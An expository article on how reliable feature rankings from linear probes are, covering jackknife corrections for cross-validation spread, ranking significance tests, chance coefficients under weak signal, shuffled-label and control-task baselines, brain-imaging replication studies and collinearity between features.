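Survey statisticians call this method the delete-a-group jackknife. Kott (1998), in *Using the Delete-a-Group Jackknife Variance Estimator in NASS Surveys*, describes its use in US agricultural surveys. Statisticians split the sample into R = 15 groups, recompute each estimate with one group left out at a time, and estimate its variance as (R − 1)/R times the sum of the recomputed estimates' squared deviations from the full-sample estimate. With R = K, this is the square of the formula above, except that the fold SD uses deviations from the mean over folds.

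Averaging the coefficients over the folds doesn't reduce the standard error because, in this approximation, their mean is exactly w, the coefficient from the full data. Dividing the fold SD by √K, as one would for K independent measurements, gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of K − 1, which is four with five folds and nine with ten. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) similarly notes that averaging validation results over K folds would reduce uncertainty at the usual rate only if the folds were independent replications.

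Held-out scores are harder to correct than coefficients. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested confidence intervals for cross-validated scores on 1,833 datasets. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 55% of the time, and a standard correction for overlapping folds raised this to only about 76%. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a K-fold cross-validation score is unbiased for every data distribution. They also showed that estimators that ignore correlations between errors can grossly underestimate this variance.

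Their theorem is about scores and doesn't rule out the jackknife for coefficients. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) explain in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that every example affects a score in two ways, through its own prediction error when it is held out and through the models it helps to train. An example affects a coefficient only through training, which makes the simple calculation above possible.

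### Where the correction fails

The jackknife works for quantities that change smoothly as examples enter or leave the data, but lasso coefficients don't change smoothly because the penalty sets small ones to exactly zero. Suppose a feature's unpenalised coefficient is 0.06 on the full data, with a standard error of 0.03, and the lasso removes every feature below 0.10. With five folds, the unpenalised coefficients scatter around 0.06 with an SD of only 0.017, so all five will usually be below 0.10. The lasso coefficient is then zero in every fold, and so are the fold SD and the corrected standard error. But if the true value is also 0.06, about one new dataset in eleven would give an unpenalised coefficient above 0.10, and the lasso would keep the feature.

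Having more features than training examples causes a different problem. With 1,000 examples and 900 features, an unpenalised linear regression has a unique solution on the full data. With five folds, each probe has only 800 examples, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit them perfectly, so we can learn little about the full-data fit from the spread of the five probes. A ridge penalty makes the solution unique again but changes the multiplier. If uncorrelated features far outnumber the examples, a ridge coefficient behaves like a sum of contributions rather than an average, so the correct multiplier is about √K, which is 2.2 for five folds instead of 1.8.

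The fold SD is also a rough estimate when it comes from very few folds. With five folds, it falls between 0.35 and 1.67 times its long-run value 95% of the time. Kott therefore uses a t-distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, which widens a 95% interval by 10% for 15 groups. The same adjustment widens it by 15% for ten folds and 42% for five.

The correction can also be too large. Kott shows that the jackknife variance is too large on average when a survey draws fewer than five units from each of its strata, the subgroups it samples separately. A comparable probing dataset might contain three prompts on each of many fixed topics.

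### When is the order of two features secure?

With a standard error for each coefficient, we can ask whether one feature really ranks above another. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, give a simple condition. They study methods that score how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction, where the scores can change each time the method runs. The mathematics applies to any two independent random quantities. If these have means μ₁ > μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and if

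σ₁² + σ₂² ≤ ε(μ₁ − μ₂)²

then the first exceeds the second with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its mean. The order can reverse only if the difference between the two quantities misses its mean by at least the whole gap μ₁ − μ₂. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of such a miss is at most the variance of the difference divided by the squared gap.

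Chebyshev's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so the guarantee is weak. If the coefficients are approximately normal, the probability is

P(first > second) ≈ Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose five-fold cross-validation gives two features mean absolute coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25, each with a fold SD of 0.02. If we take those SDs at face value, the difference of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028, so it is 1.8 standard deviations from zero. After the correction, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.036 and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.051, so it is 1.0 standard deviation from zero.

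| | Gap ÷ SD of difference | Chebyshev guarantee | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold SD at face value | 1.8 | at least 68% | 96% |
| Corrected standard error | 1.0 | none | 84% |

The 96% is how often a probe from another split of the same data would put the two features in this order. The 84% is how often a probe from a new dataset would do so, but only if 0.30 and 0.25 are the true values. Both values are estimates, and allowing for their error lowers the chance that a new dataset of the same size would reproduce the order to about 76%. With five folds, a 95% test based on the t-distribution would require a gap of about 0.14, nearly three times the observed one. Even by the normal approximation, a gap of 0.05 would need about four times as much data to be significant.

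Both formulas assume that the two coefficients vary independently, which is often false, especially when their features are correlated. It is safer to subtract one absolute coefficient from the other within each fold and apply the correction to the SD of the differences. For example, features A and B in the earlier invented table have mean coefficients of 0.80 and 0.40. If we treat them as independent, the gap is 4.2 corrected standard deviations. Using the SD of the five differences (0.42, 0.33, 0.47, 0.33 and 0.45) reduces the gap to 3.4, because B tends to be small in the folds where A is large, but the order of A and B is still secure.

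The correction also changes how to read the audit by Ma and Zhang, whose raw SDs must be multiplied by 2 because they used random 80% training sets. In OULAD, their largest dataset, the gap between the coefficients of the two leading features is only about 0.8 corrected standard deviations of the difference, if the two coefficients vary independently. A new sample of students could therefore easily reverse the order of these features, even though it looked safe judged by the raw SDs.

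### The boundary of a top-k set

A top-k set is correct only if every feature inside it truly ranks above every feature outside it. Conti and colleagues extend their condition to top-k sets by adding up the error probabilities ε of all these pairs. The top 10 of 4,000 features give 10 × 3,990 = 39,900 pairs, so guaranteeing the set with 95% probability requires an average ε of at most 0.00000125. If all the gaps were equally large, Chebyshev's inequality would require each to be 893 times the standard deviation of the difference. The normal approximation reduces this to 4.7 times. With the standard errors of the last example, the tenth feature would then have to lead the eleventh by 0.24, almost as much as its entire coefficient.

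This requirement is stricter than necessary, since most features usually lie far below the boundary. But with many irrelevant features, some may still rank high by chance, even if each one is unlikely to. Among 4,000 irrelevant, uncorrelated features, the largest absolute coefficient is typically about 3.8 standard errors from zero. With five folds, that is almost seven times the SD across folds. That feature will have the same sign in every fold and look very stable, although it has no relation to the label.

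Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, offer tests that are more powerful than adding up error probabilities. One test compares the top feature with all the others. If it is significantly ahead of each of them, the test compares the second feature with everything below it, and so on until a comparison fails. The ranks confirmed up to that point are all correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the user's chosen error rate. A second test checks the top-k set for a fixed k, ignoring the order within it.

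When the closest competitor is the next feature down, the comparison is a z-test. The gap must be at least 1.96 standard deviations of the difference for α = 0.05, and at least 1.64 for α = 0.10. The features with coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25 would therefore pass at α = 0.10 using their raw fold SDs, but fail using corrected standard errors.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method on SHAP and LIME, two ways of explaining a model's individual predictions. Both estimate their scores from random draws, so running them twice can produce different rankings. In SHAP experiments on five datasets, the error rate never exceeded α. But the tests often confirmed very little. For one dataset of credit applicants, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at α = 0.05.

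These guarantees cover the random draws made while explaining a fixed model. For scores that describe a model's overall behaviour, they can also cover the choice of inputs used to compute the scores. They don't cover the choice of training data. A linear probe's coefficients involve no random draws once the training data are fixed, so a single trained probe has no such randomness to test. Using the method for coefficients therefore requires standard errors that reflect how the coefficients would vary with new training data, such as the jackknife ones. The tests also assume that the scores are independent, normal and unbiased. Correlated features violate independence, and penalties that shrink the coefficients introduce bias.

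### Repeated folds, bootstrap samples and disjoint subsets

Researchers can also resample the data by repeating cross-validation with new shuffles, drawing bootstrap samples, or training probes on separate subsets. The approximation that gave the multiplier for folds also works for these schemes. The third column of the table gives the correlation between two probes' coefficients when all coefficients are noise. The last column gives the multiplier that converts the SD over probes into the standard error of a coefficient from the full data.

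| Scheme | Data per probe | Correlation from noise alone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds | 80% | 0.75 | 1.79 |
| Random 80% subsets | 80% | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Bootstrap samples | 63% (with repeats) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Random halves | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two disjoint halves | 50% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ten disjoint tenths | 10% | 0 | 0.32 |

Repeating the random split into folds gives a steadier estimate of the fold SD, which is useful when one run has only five probes. The multiplier remains 1.79 if the analyst computes the SD within each run and then averages over runs. But a hundred repetitions contain no more information about a new dataset than the original examples do. O'Connell and Speiser make the same distinction for scores, dividing their variance into a part from sampling the data and a part from assigning examples to folds at random. Only the second part can shrink when the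 analyst repeats the splits.

The SD of a coefficient across bootstrap samples directly estimates its standard error. The SD across random halves does too, and no half contains repeated examples. Stability selection, a method that keeps the features selected in a large share of subsamples, usually uses random halves. Shah and Samworth's version, explained in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014), pairs each half with its complement, so the two probes in a pair share no examples. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a software tool built around stability selection, this version also limits the expected number of falsely selected features.

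Stability scores from different schemes are not comparable, because the schemes differ in both overlap and training size. A correlation of 0.75 between folds could come from noise alone, whereas the same value between disjoint halves would be strong evidence of a shared pattern. Similarly, a selection frequency of 80% means something different for folds than for bootstrap samples, even with the same cutoff k. But low agreement between disjoint subsets may understate how well the full data determine the ranking, because each probe has less data and so its coefficients are noisier than those of the full-data probe.

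Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability of molecular signatures*, measured stability by counting the genes that two selected lists had in common. They used four breast cancer datasets with 125 to 286 patients each, and compared lists from subsets that shared 80% of their patients, from halves that shared none, and from two different datasets. Only the last comparison shows whether a list holds up for patients from another study.

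In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had the language model Gemma-3-1B respond to toxic online comments and trained probes to predict from its activations whether a response was toxic. They trained ten ridge-penalised logistic probes on disjoint sets of 500 examples each. The cosine similarity between the probes' coefficient vectors averaged only 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. This is well above chance for activations with more than a thousand dimensions, so the vectors had something in common, but their rankings of individual dimensions must have differed a great deal.

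Cross-validation would have made the same probes look far more consistent. A cosine of 0.25 between independent probes suggests that about a quarter of each vector's squared length is shared signal and the rest is noise. In five-fold cross-validation on 625 examples, each probe would also train on 500, but any two would share 75% of them. The expected cosine similarity would then be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.81. Sampling noise is enough to explain the differences between the independent probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that convergence to different local minima was partly responsible, but logistic regression with a ridge penalty has only one minimum.

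A ranking that agrees across overlapping training sets can still be reliable if the dataset is large. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, used boosted decision trees to predict whether students would answer their next question correctly. They ranked 13 features by average absolute SHAP value and found Spearman correlations between 0.989 and 1.000 across folds, random seeds and two versions of SHAP. Each "fold" trained on a random 70% of the students, and they warn that agreement between these folds "is not agreement across independent samples". The 15 runs per dataset used only seven different splits, because the random seeds overlapped.

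For the leading feature, the gap in importance between first and second place is better evidence than the correlations. In the larger dataset, with 18,022 students, problem difficulty has an importance of 0.594 and the student's previous accuracy on the skill has 0.322, with SDs of 0.007 and 0.004 over the runs. The multiplier that corrects these SDs is about 1.5 for random 70% subsets. It is only a rough guide for tree models, but the gap is more than 20 corrected SDs, so problem difficulty clearly ranks first for students from this population.

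### Why near-duplicate prompts belong in one fold

All these corrections assume that the examples are independent. In probing datasets they often aren't, because researchers write a few hundred prompts and then expand them with paraphrases, templates or several sampled responses. If variants of the same prompt end up in different folds, leaving out a fold removes little information, since near-copies of its examples remain in the training set. The probes then agree even more closely, and the held-out scores are too high.

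Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples consists of 200 prompts with five nearly identical paraphrases each. It contains little more information than 200 independent examples, but with random folds the jackknife treats it as 1,000. The resulting standard error is too small by a factor of up to √5 ≈ 2.2. After including the usual multiplier of 1.8, the true standard error may be four times the fold SD.

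The remedy is to assign whole groups to folds, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with reasoning questions. Each group should include everything from the same source, such as all paraphrases of a prompt, all sentences from a document or all turns of a conversation. The jackknife then leaves out independent units again. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) develops jackknife standard errors for linear regression on such clustered data. Grouping usually increases the fold SD, and some of the increase can come from differences in the folds' mix of examples. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* treats this as separate from overlap, because an uneven mix changes what each model has to learn.

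Grouped folds don't help when duplicates contaminate the features. Padi and colleagues kept all of a student's answers in the same part of each split, but one of their datasets listed an answer once for every skill it involved. Only 283,105 of its 459,208 rows were distinct answers. The copies were next to each other in a student's history, so the feature for recent accuracy often included the answer that the model had to predict. This feature ranked first of 13, but fell to fifth after the researchers removed the duplicates.

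## Why does weak predictive signal make a ranking uninformative?

Sorting 500 coefficients always produces a top ten, even when the probe predicts no better than chance. In any finite dataset, a feature unrelated to the label still correlates slightly with it by chance, and an unpenalised probe gives that feature a nonzero coefficient. When the signal is weak, these chance coefficients are as large as those of the relevant features, and irrelevant features can fill most of the top ten.

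### How large coefficients get by chance

Suppose a linear regression probe has p uncorrelated features, n training examples and no penalty, and the label has unit standard deviation, as the features do. The standard error of each coefficient is then about

√((1 − R²) / (n − p − 1))

Here R² is the share of the label's variance that the best possible linear probe would explain. A higher R² lowers the standard error only modestly, with an R² of 0.5 reducing it by 29% compared with no signal. The number of examples matters more, and each additional feature offsets one example.

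The largest of many noise coefficients lies much further from zero than a typical one. The probability that a single noise coefficient is more than t standard errors from zero falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), so about p × e^(−t²/2) of p features are that far out. This number falls to one when t = √(2 ln p), which is therefore roughly how many standard errors the largest noise coefficient is from zero. For 500 features the formula gives 3.5, slightly above the typical value of 3.2.

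Suppose a probe is fit to n = 2,000 examples with p = 500 features, and only one feature is related to the label, with a true coefficient of 0.05. The standard error of each coefficient is 0.026, so the largest coefficient among the irrelevant features is typically about 0.08. Even if the probe estimates the relevant feature's coefficient at exactly 0.05, about 26 irrelevant features will rank above it. Because that estimate varies, the relevant feature ranks first in about 11% of datasets and in the top ten in about a third.

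More data would reverse this, but it takes a lot:

| Examples | Standard error | Typical largest noise coefficient | Chance that the real feature ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.026 | 0.08 | 11% |
| 4,600 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 49% |
| 10,500 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 95% |

Adding features has the opposite effect. With 1,900 features and 2,000 examples, n − p − 1 is only 99, so the standard error rises to 0.10 and the largest noise coefficient to about 0.36.

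Coefficients that are mostly noise also make predictions worse. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) shows that for uncorrelated features of unit variance, the expected prediction error is the unexplainable variance plus the sum of the squared errors of the coefficients. In the first row of the table, these squared errors add up to 500 × 0.026² ≈ 0.33, so the held-out R² is about −0.33. A strong ridge penalty would raise it to about zero by shrinking all the coefficients, but they would still be mostly noise. A ranking from a probe with a held-out R² near zero is therefore no better than one from a probe with a clearly negative R².

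### When weak signal is enough

For uncorrelated scaled features, R² is the sum of the squared true coefficients, so the effect of a weak signal on the ranking depends on how many features share it. If 500 features share an R² of 0.05 equally, each has a true coefficient of 0.01, which is less than half a standard error with 2,000 examples. If only five features share it, each has a coefficient of 0.10, or four standard errors, and will usually rank above the noise. The probe predicts equally badly in both cases, but the ranking can identify the predictive features only in the second.

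We can also calculate how similar two probes' coefficients should be. If the probes come from independent datasets of the same size, the expected cosine similarity is about

R² / (R² + p × standard error²)

The table compares this with the similarity between the folds of a single dataset, again for 2,000 examples and 500 features.

| True R² | Two independent datasets | Five folds of one dataset |
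|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With an R² of 0.05, the similarity between folds is 0.71, which seems high but is barely above the 0.67 that pure noise gives with five folds. (The earlier table lists 0.75 for pure noise because it applies when there are many more examples than features.) The similarity with a second dataset would be only 0.14.

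*Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) distinguishes models that perform badly because they have too few examples from models that lack important features. By the formulas above, having too few examples is worse for the ranking. Suppose the probe's 500 features explain only 2% of the label's variance because the rest depends on things nobody measured. With 200,000 examples, the expected similarity between independent probes is still 0.89. A ranking is uninformative when the signal is too weak for the number of examples and features, so no single AUROC or R² can serve as a threshold for every dataset.

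### Refitting on shuffled labels

These formulas assume uncorrelated features and no penalty, and most probes violate both assumptions. Researchers can instead measure the noise level directly:

1. Shuffle the labels across the examples and leave the features as they are.
2. Run the whole procedure on the shuffled data, including the split into folds, the scaling and any filter that uses the labels.
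3. Record the held-out score, the largest absolute coefficient and the agreement between folds.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and compare the results with those for the real labels.

Shuffling the labels breaks any link between the features and the label but preserves the correlations among the features. In the case with 2,000 examples and 500 features, the largest coefficient would exceed 0.10 in about one shuffle out of 20. A coefficient above 0.10 on the real labels is therefore unlikely to be pure noise, but one of 0.08 could easily be noise, even if it ranks first.

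Agreement between folds stays well above zero on shuffled labels because the overlapping training sets share the same accidental patterns. The researcher therefore has to shuffle the labels once, before splitting the data. Shuffling again for every fold would destroy the shared patterns and push this baseline towards zero, so almost any agreement on the real labels would look impressive.

When comparing the real coefficients with those from shuffled labels, it's better to use the penalty strength λ selected for the real labels in both cases. If cross-validation tunes λ on the shuffled labels, it will usually choose a very strong penalty, since there is nothing to predict. The shuffled coefficients then shrink to almost nothing, which makes the real ones look large. If all paraphrases of a prompt have the same label, the shuffle should move labels between whole prompts, or it will understate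 how large accidental coefficients can get.

Some studies use shuffled labels to decide whether to interpret the coefficients. *Recognition of flight cadets brain functional magnetic resonance imaging data* trains classifiers on four measures of brain activity and examines the weights only for the two measures whose classifiers beat the shuffled baseline. This check is sensible, but it only shows that the classifier as a whole has found some signal. The study then averages each feature's absolute weight over five folds and highlights connections whose weight exceeds the mean by more than one standard deviation. Some features will exceed that threshold in almost any list of weights, including one from shuffled labels. Comparing the largest weights with those from the shuffled fits would have been a better test.

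### Control tasks

Shuffling the labels across examples makes them impossible to predict on held-out data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a baseline that a probe can learn. In its control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "run" as a preposition. A probe can then do well on new sentences only by memorising the tags of words in its training data.

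Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents them.

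The linear probe predicts the control task's meaningless tags with 71.2% accuracy, far better than chance, so its coefficients must reflect a real pattern in the activations: which neurons help to identify particular words. A ranking from the control task could therefore be stable and beat the shuffled baseline, yet have nothing to do with grammar. If the same neurons rank highest for both the real and the control task, it may be because they help to identify words.

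*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but two earlier papers criticise the measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of natural language and may make the task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It reports that control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy also depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers also suggests this. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), which they attribute to word identity being easier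 to read from the first layer. Low selectivity is a reason to check what the top features encode, but it doesn't prove that the probe has learned nothing about the property.

The same idea applies to datasets built from templates or topics, where each template can be given a random label. If each template stays within one fold, a probe can't predict these labels by memorising templates, because it is never tested on a template it trained on. With random folds it can, and a high score on the random labels would be a sign that the probe may be memorising templates on the real task too.

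### Evidence from brain imaging

The most direct tests of how signal affects coefficients come from brain imaging, where researchers also fit linear models to far more correlated features than they have examples. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, used brain scans of young adults at rest. Each of their 70,500 features was the correlation between the activity of two brain regions. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, trained a model on each half and compared the two sets of weights, repeating this 100 times. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of weights. The results for ridge models, averaged over the splits:

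| Target | Correlation of predictions with true values | ICC of weights between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Crystallised intelligence | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The features are the same in every row, so poor brain measurements can't fully explain the low values in the first three. Tian and Zalesky also retrained the models on shuffled targets. Both the predictions and the agreement between halves were significantly better than this baseline, even for cognition. The weights therefore contained some information about cognition, but far too little to identify the most important connections. In one typical split for fluid intelligence, the regions with the largest positive weights were in different parts of the brain in the two halves.

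Tian and Zalesky found that weights from independent halves agreed poorly for cognition and only fairly for sex. Cross-validation would not have revealed this, because the agreement between folds exceeded 0.98 when they ran ten-fold cross-validation inside each half.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 5,260 children, 87,571 connections and 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. They grouped the research sites into ten clusters and used all 126 ways of dividing them in half. Even with about 2,630 children per half, the weights of kernel ridge regression, which was equivalent to a linear model here, had an average ICC of only 0.16 for cognition. The average was 0.09 for personality and 0.08 for mental health, which were both harder to predict than cognition.

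Across the 36 measures, the correlation between prediction accuracy and the reliability of these weights was 0.97. This relation holds when only the target changes and the model, features and sample size stay the same, but it doesn't hold across models. For cognition, ordinary linear ridge regression predicted better than the kernel version (a correlation of 0.25 versus 0.16), but its weights were half as reliable, with an ICC of 0.08. Lasso predicted about as well as the kernel version, but its ICC was 0.02.

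The relation between accuracy and reliability can reverse when the features change. Tian and Zalesky divided the brain into between 15 and 300 networks, giving about a hundred to tens of thousands of connections. The finest division predicted best, but its weights for cognition had an ICC below 0.1. With the coarsest division, the ICC rose above 0.3 and accuracy fell by 9% to 45%. A researcher who picks the model or feature set with the best held-out score may therefore get a less reliable ranking.

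Both studies also tried the Haufe transform, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's prediction. This makes a conditional measure closer to a marginal one. In the larger study, it raised the ICC for cognition from 0.16 to 0.75. With 200 people per half, it raised the average for fluid intelligence only from 0.11 to 0.18, and the standard deviation over splits grew from 0.04 to 0.25, so a single pair of halves could agree well or not at all. Chen and colleagues recommend against interpreting the original weights even with a few thousand participants. They prove that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for accurate importance scores, because it depends only on the scores' variance, not their bias.

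Rauland, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Weak and unstable prediction of personality from the structural connectome*, tried to predict five personality traits from the physical connections in the brains of up to 426 adults. They ran 3,420 ridge pipelines that varied in how they divided the brain, measured the connections, grouped the participants and selected features. There was almost no predictive signal, and the average correlation between predicted and true scores was −0.003. Only 262 of more than 123,000 results exceeded 0.2, and the best was 0.31. Ranking pipelines by score has the same flaw as ranking coefficients, because the best of many can look good by chance. When Rauland and colleagues chose the features inside the training data instead of picking the best test result, accuracy dropped in almost every case.

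Rauland and colleagues didn't rank coefficients, but they mapped how well each region's connections predicted each trait. The maps differed between traits, whereas maps from shuffled scores were close to zero everywhere. That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems if each of the 100 repetitions used a new shuffle, because averaging over shuffles cancels accidental patterns that remain in the map for the real scores. A map from a single shuffle would be a fairer comparison. Rauland and colleagues decline to interpret the regions in detail because the accuracy is so low.

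### Why good predictions don't guarantee a good ranking

Strong signal alone doesn't make a ranking reliable. In Tian and Zalesky's study, the ridge models predicted sex well, yet the ICC of their weights was only 0.34. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a large study of tabular data, found that popular interpretation methods were often less stable than the models' predictions, and that their stability wasn't associated with accuracy. This doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.97 in Chen and colleagues' study, which compared different targets for one model and one set of features. In a study of language models, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), the best-predicted of three datasets also had the most stable neuron selection, though even that selection was only moderately stable.

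A ranking can be uninformative because correlated features can replace one another without loss of accuracy, or because many features may each carry a little of the signal. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects factual errors from a language model's neurons, compares selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. Selection helped when the probe was limited to very few neurons, but random sets of a few hundred recovered much of the same signal. A good score from a few hundred top-ranked neurons is therefore weak evidence that the ranking chose the right ones.

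The difference between prediction and ranking is clearest in probes trained on very few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples, since a model that rarely misbehaves may provide only a few. They compared balanced training sets with sets containing 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty. The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty, but the gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

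Tyagi and Heimersheim measured only predictions, and extra negatives do much less for a ranking. Consider a simple probe that weights each feature by the difference between its means in the two classes. For features of unit standard deviation, the standard error of that difference is

√(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With ten of each it is 0.45. Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.32, and no number of negatives can bring it below that, because the ten positives alone contribute √(1/10) ≈ 0.32.

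Suppose there are 4,000 uncorrelated features, each of which is 0.1 standard deviations higher in the positive class. With ten positives and ten negatives, this probe would reach an AUROC of about 0.84, and with 1,750 negatives about 0.91. It predicts well because the 4,000 small differences add up, while the errors in the weights largely cancel. But the features are all equally informative, so their ranking is due to chance. The top feature would appear to differ between the classes by about 1.2 standard deviations, twelve times the true difference. A second probe trained on ten other positives would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the first, though its AUROC would be just as good.

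Artificial examples don't solve this problem either. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives with these emails raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, and they suggest this happened because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. Features that respond to this style could rise to the top of a ranking, and they would do so in every fold if each fold contained generated emails. As with paraphrased prompts, the fold SD would then be too small.

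## Why do correlated features change places from fold to fold?

Even when the signal is strong, a probe may not reliably rank two closely correlated features. It can estimate what each one adds only from examples in which the two differ, and such features seldom differ by much.

### Two features with correlation ρ

Suppose a linear regression probe has no penalty and two features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean zero and unit standard deviation. Their correlation is ρ. There are n examples, and the part of the label that the features can't explain has standard deviation σ. We can rewrite the probe's output in terms of the sum and the difference of the features:

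w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

This helps because the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so each gets its coefficient independently of the other. The coefficient of such a feature has variance σ²/(n × the feature's variance). The rest follows in four steps:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 2(1 + ρ) and the difference x₁ − x₂ has variance 2(1 − ρ). When ρ is close to 1, the difference hardly varies.
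2. The estimate of w₁ + w₂ therefore has variance 2σ²/(n(1 + ρ)), and the estimate of w₁ − w₂ has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)).
3. Since w₁ is half the total of w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, its variance is a quarter of their combined variance, which is σ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). The same holds for w₂.
4. The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is a quarter of the gap between the two variances in step 2, or −ρσ²/(n(1 − ρ²)). Dividing by the variance in step 3 gives a correlation of −ρ between the two estimates.

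If the features were uncorrelated, each coefficient would have variance σ²/n, and their sum and difference would each have variance 2σ²/n. The table shows the factor by which correlation multiplies each variance.

| Correlation ρ | Each coefficient, 1/(1 − ρ²) | Difference, 1/(1 − ρ) | Sum, 1/(1 + ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |

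At a correlation of 0.95, the difference between the coefficients has 20 times the variance it would have for uncorrelated features, while their sum has about half. The data therefore determine the pair's combined contribution but leave the order within the pair uncertain. The features trade places because the estimates are negatively correlated, so a sample that makes one coefficient too large usually makes the other too small.

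Suppose the true coefficients are 0.20 and 0.10, with ρ = 0.95, σ = 1 and 1,000 examples. Their sum, 0.30, has a standard error of 0.03, so the pair clearly matters. Their difference, 0.10, has a standard error of 0.20, so about 31% of new datasets would put the features in the wrong order, compared with 1% if the features were uncorrelated. With five-fold cross-validation, the order would differ between folds in about 42% of datasets. In another 13%, the order would be wrong in all five folds.

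The expected gap would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 15,000 examples, compared with 770 for uncorrelated features. Examples on which the two features differ widely add much more information about their order. The average squared difference is 2(1 − ρ) = 0.1, so an example on which they differ by three standard deviations, with a squared difference of 9, adds as much information as 90 average examples. But if a few such examples provide most of the information, the order can change when a fold leaves them out.

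### The variance inflation factor

With more than two features, the multiplier for the variance of coefficient j is

VIFⱼ = 1/(1 − Rⱼ²)

Statisticians call it the variance inflation factor. Rⱼ² is the R² of a linear regression that predicts feature j from all the other features in the probe. With two features, Rⱼ² equals ρ², which gives the second column of the table. The calculation doesn't use the label, so researchers can do it before training a probe.

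A factor of 10 means that the coefficient is as uncertain as it would be with uncorrelated features and a tenth of the examples. The reliability of a ranking depends on how a coefficient's standard error compares with the gap to the next feature's coefficient. A feature with a factor of 10 and 100,000 examples has a smaller standard error than an uncorrelated feature with 1,000 examples. DataScience+'s tutorial *Multicollinearity in R* (2017) gives the common rule that a factor above 10 signals a problem, but 10 is not a special threshold for rankings.

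A table of pairwise correlations may not reveal collinearity. A feature that is the sum of 20 uncorrelated features of equal variance has a correlation of only 0.22 with each of them. But the 20 together predict it perfectly, so its variance inflation factor is infinite.

### Age and experience in the wage data

The wage data in scikit-learn's tutorial, from a survey of 534 people, are an extreme case. R Documentation's *Determinants of Wages Data (CPS 1985)* defines work experience as potential experience, calculated as age minus years of education minus 6.

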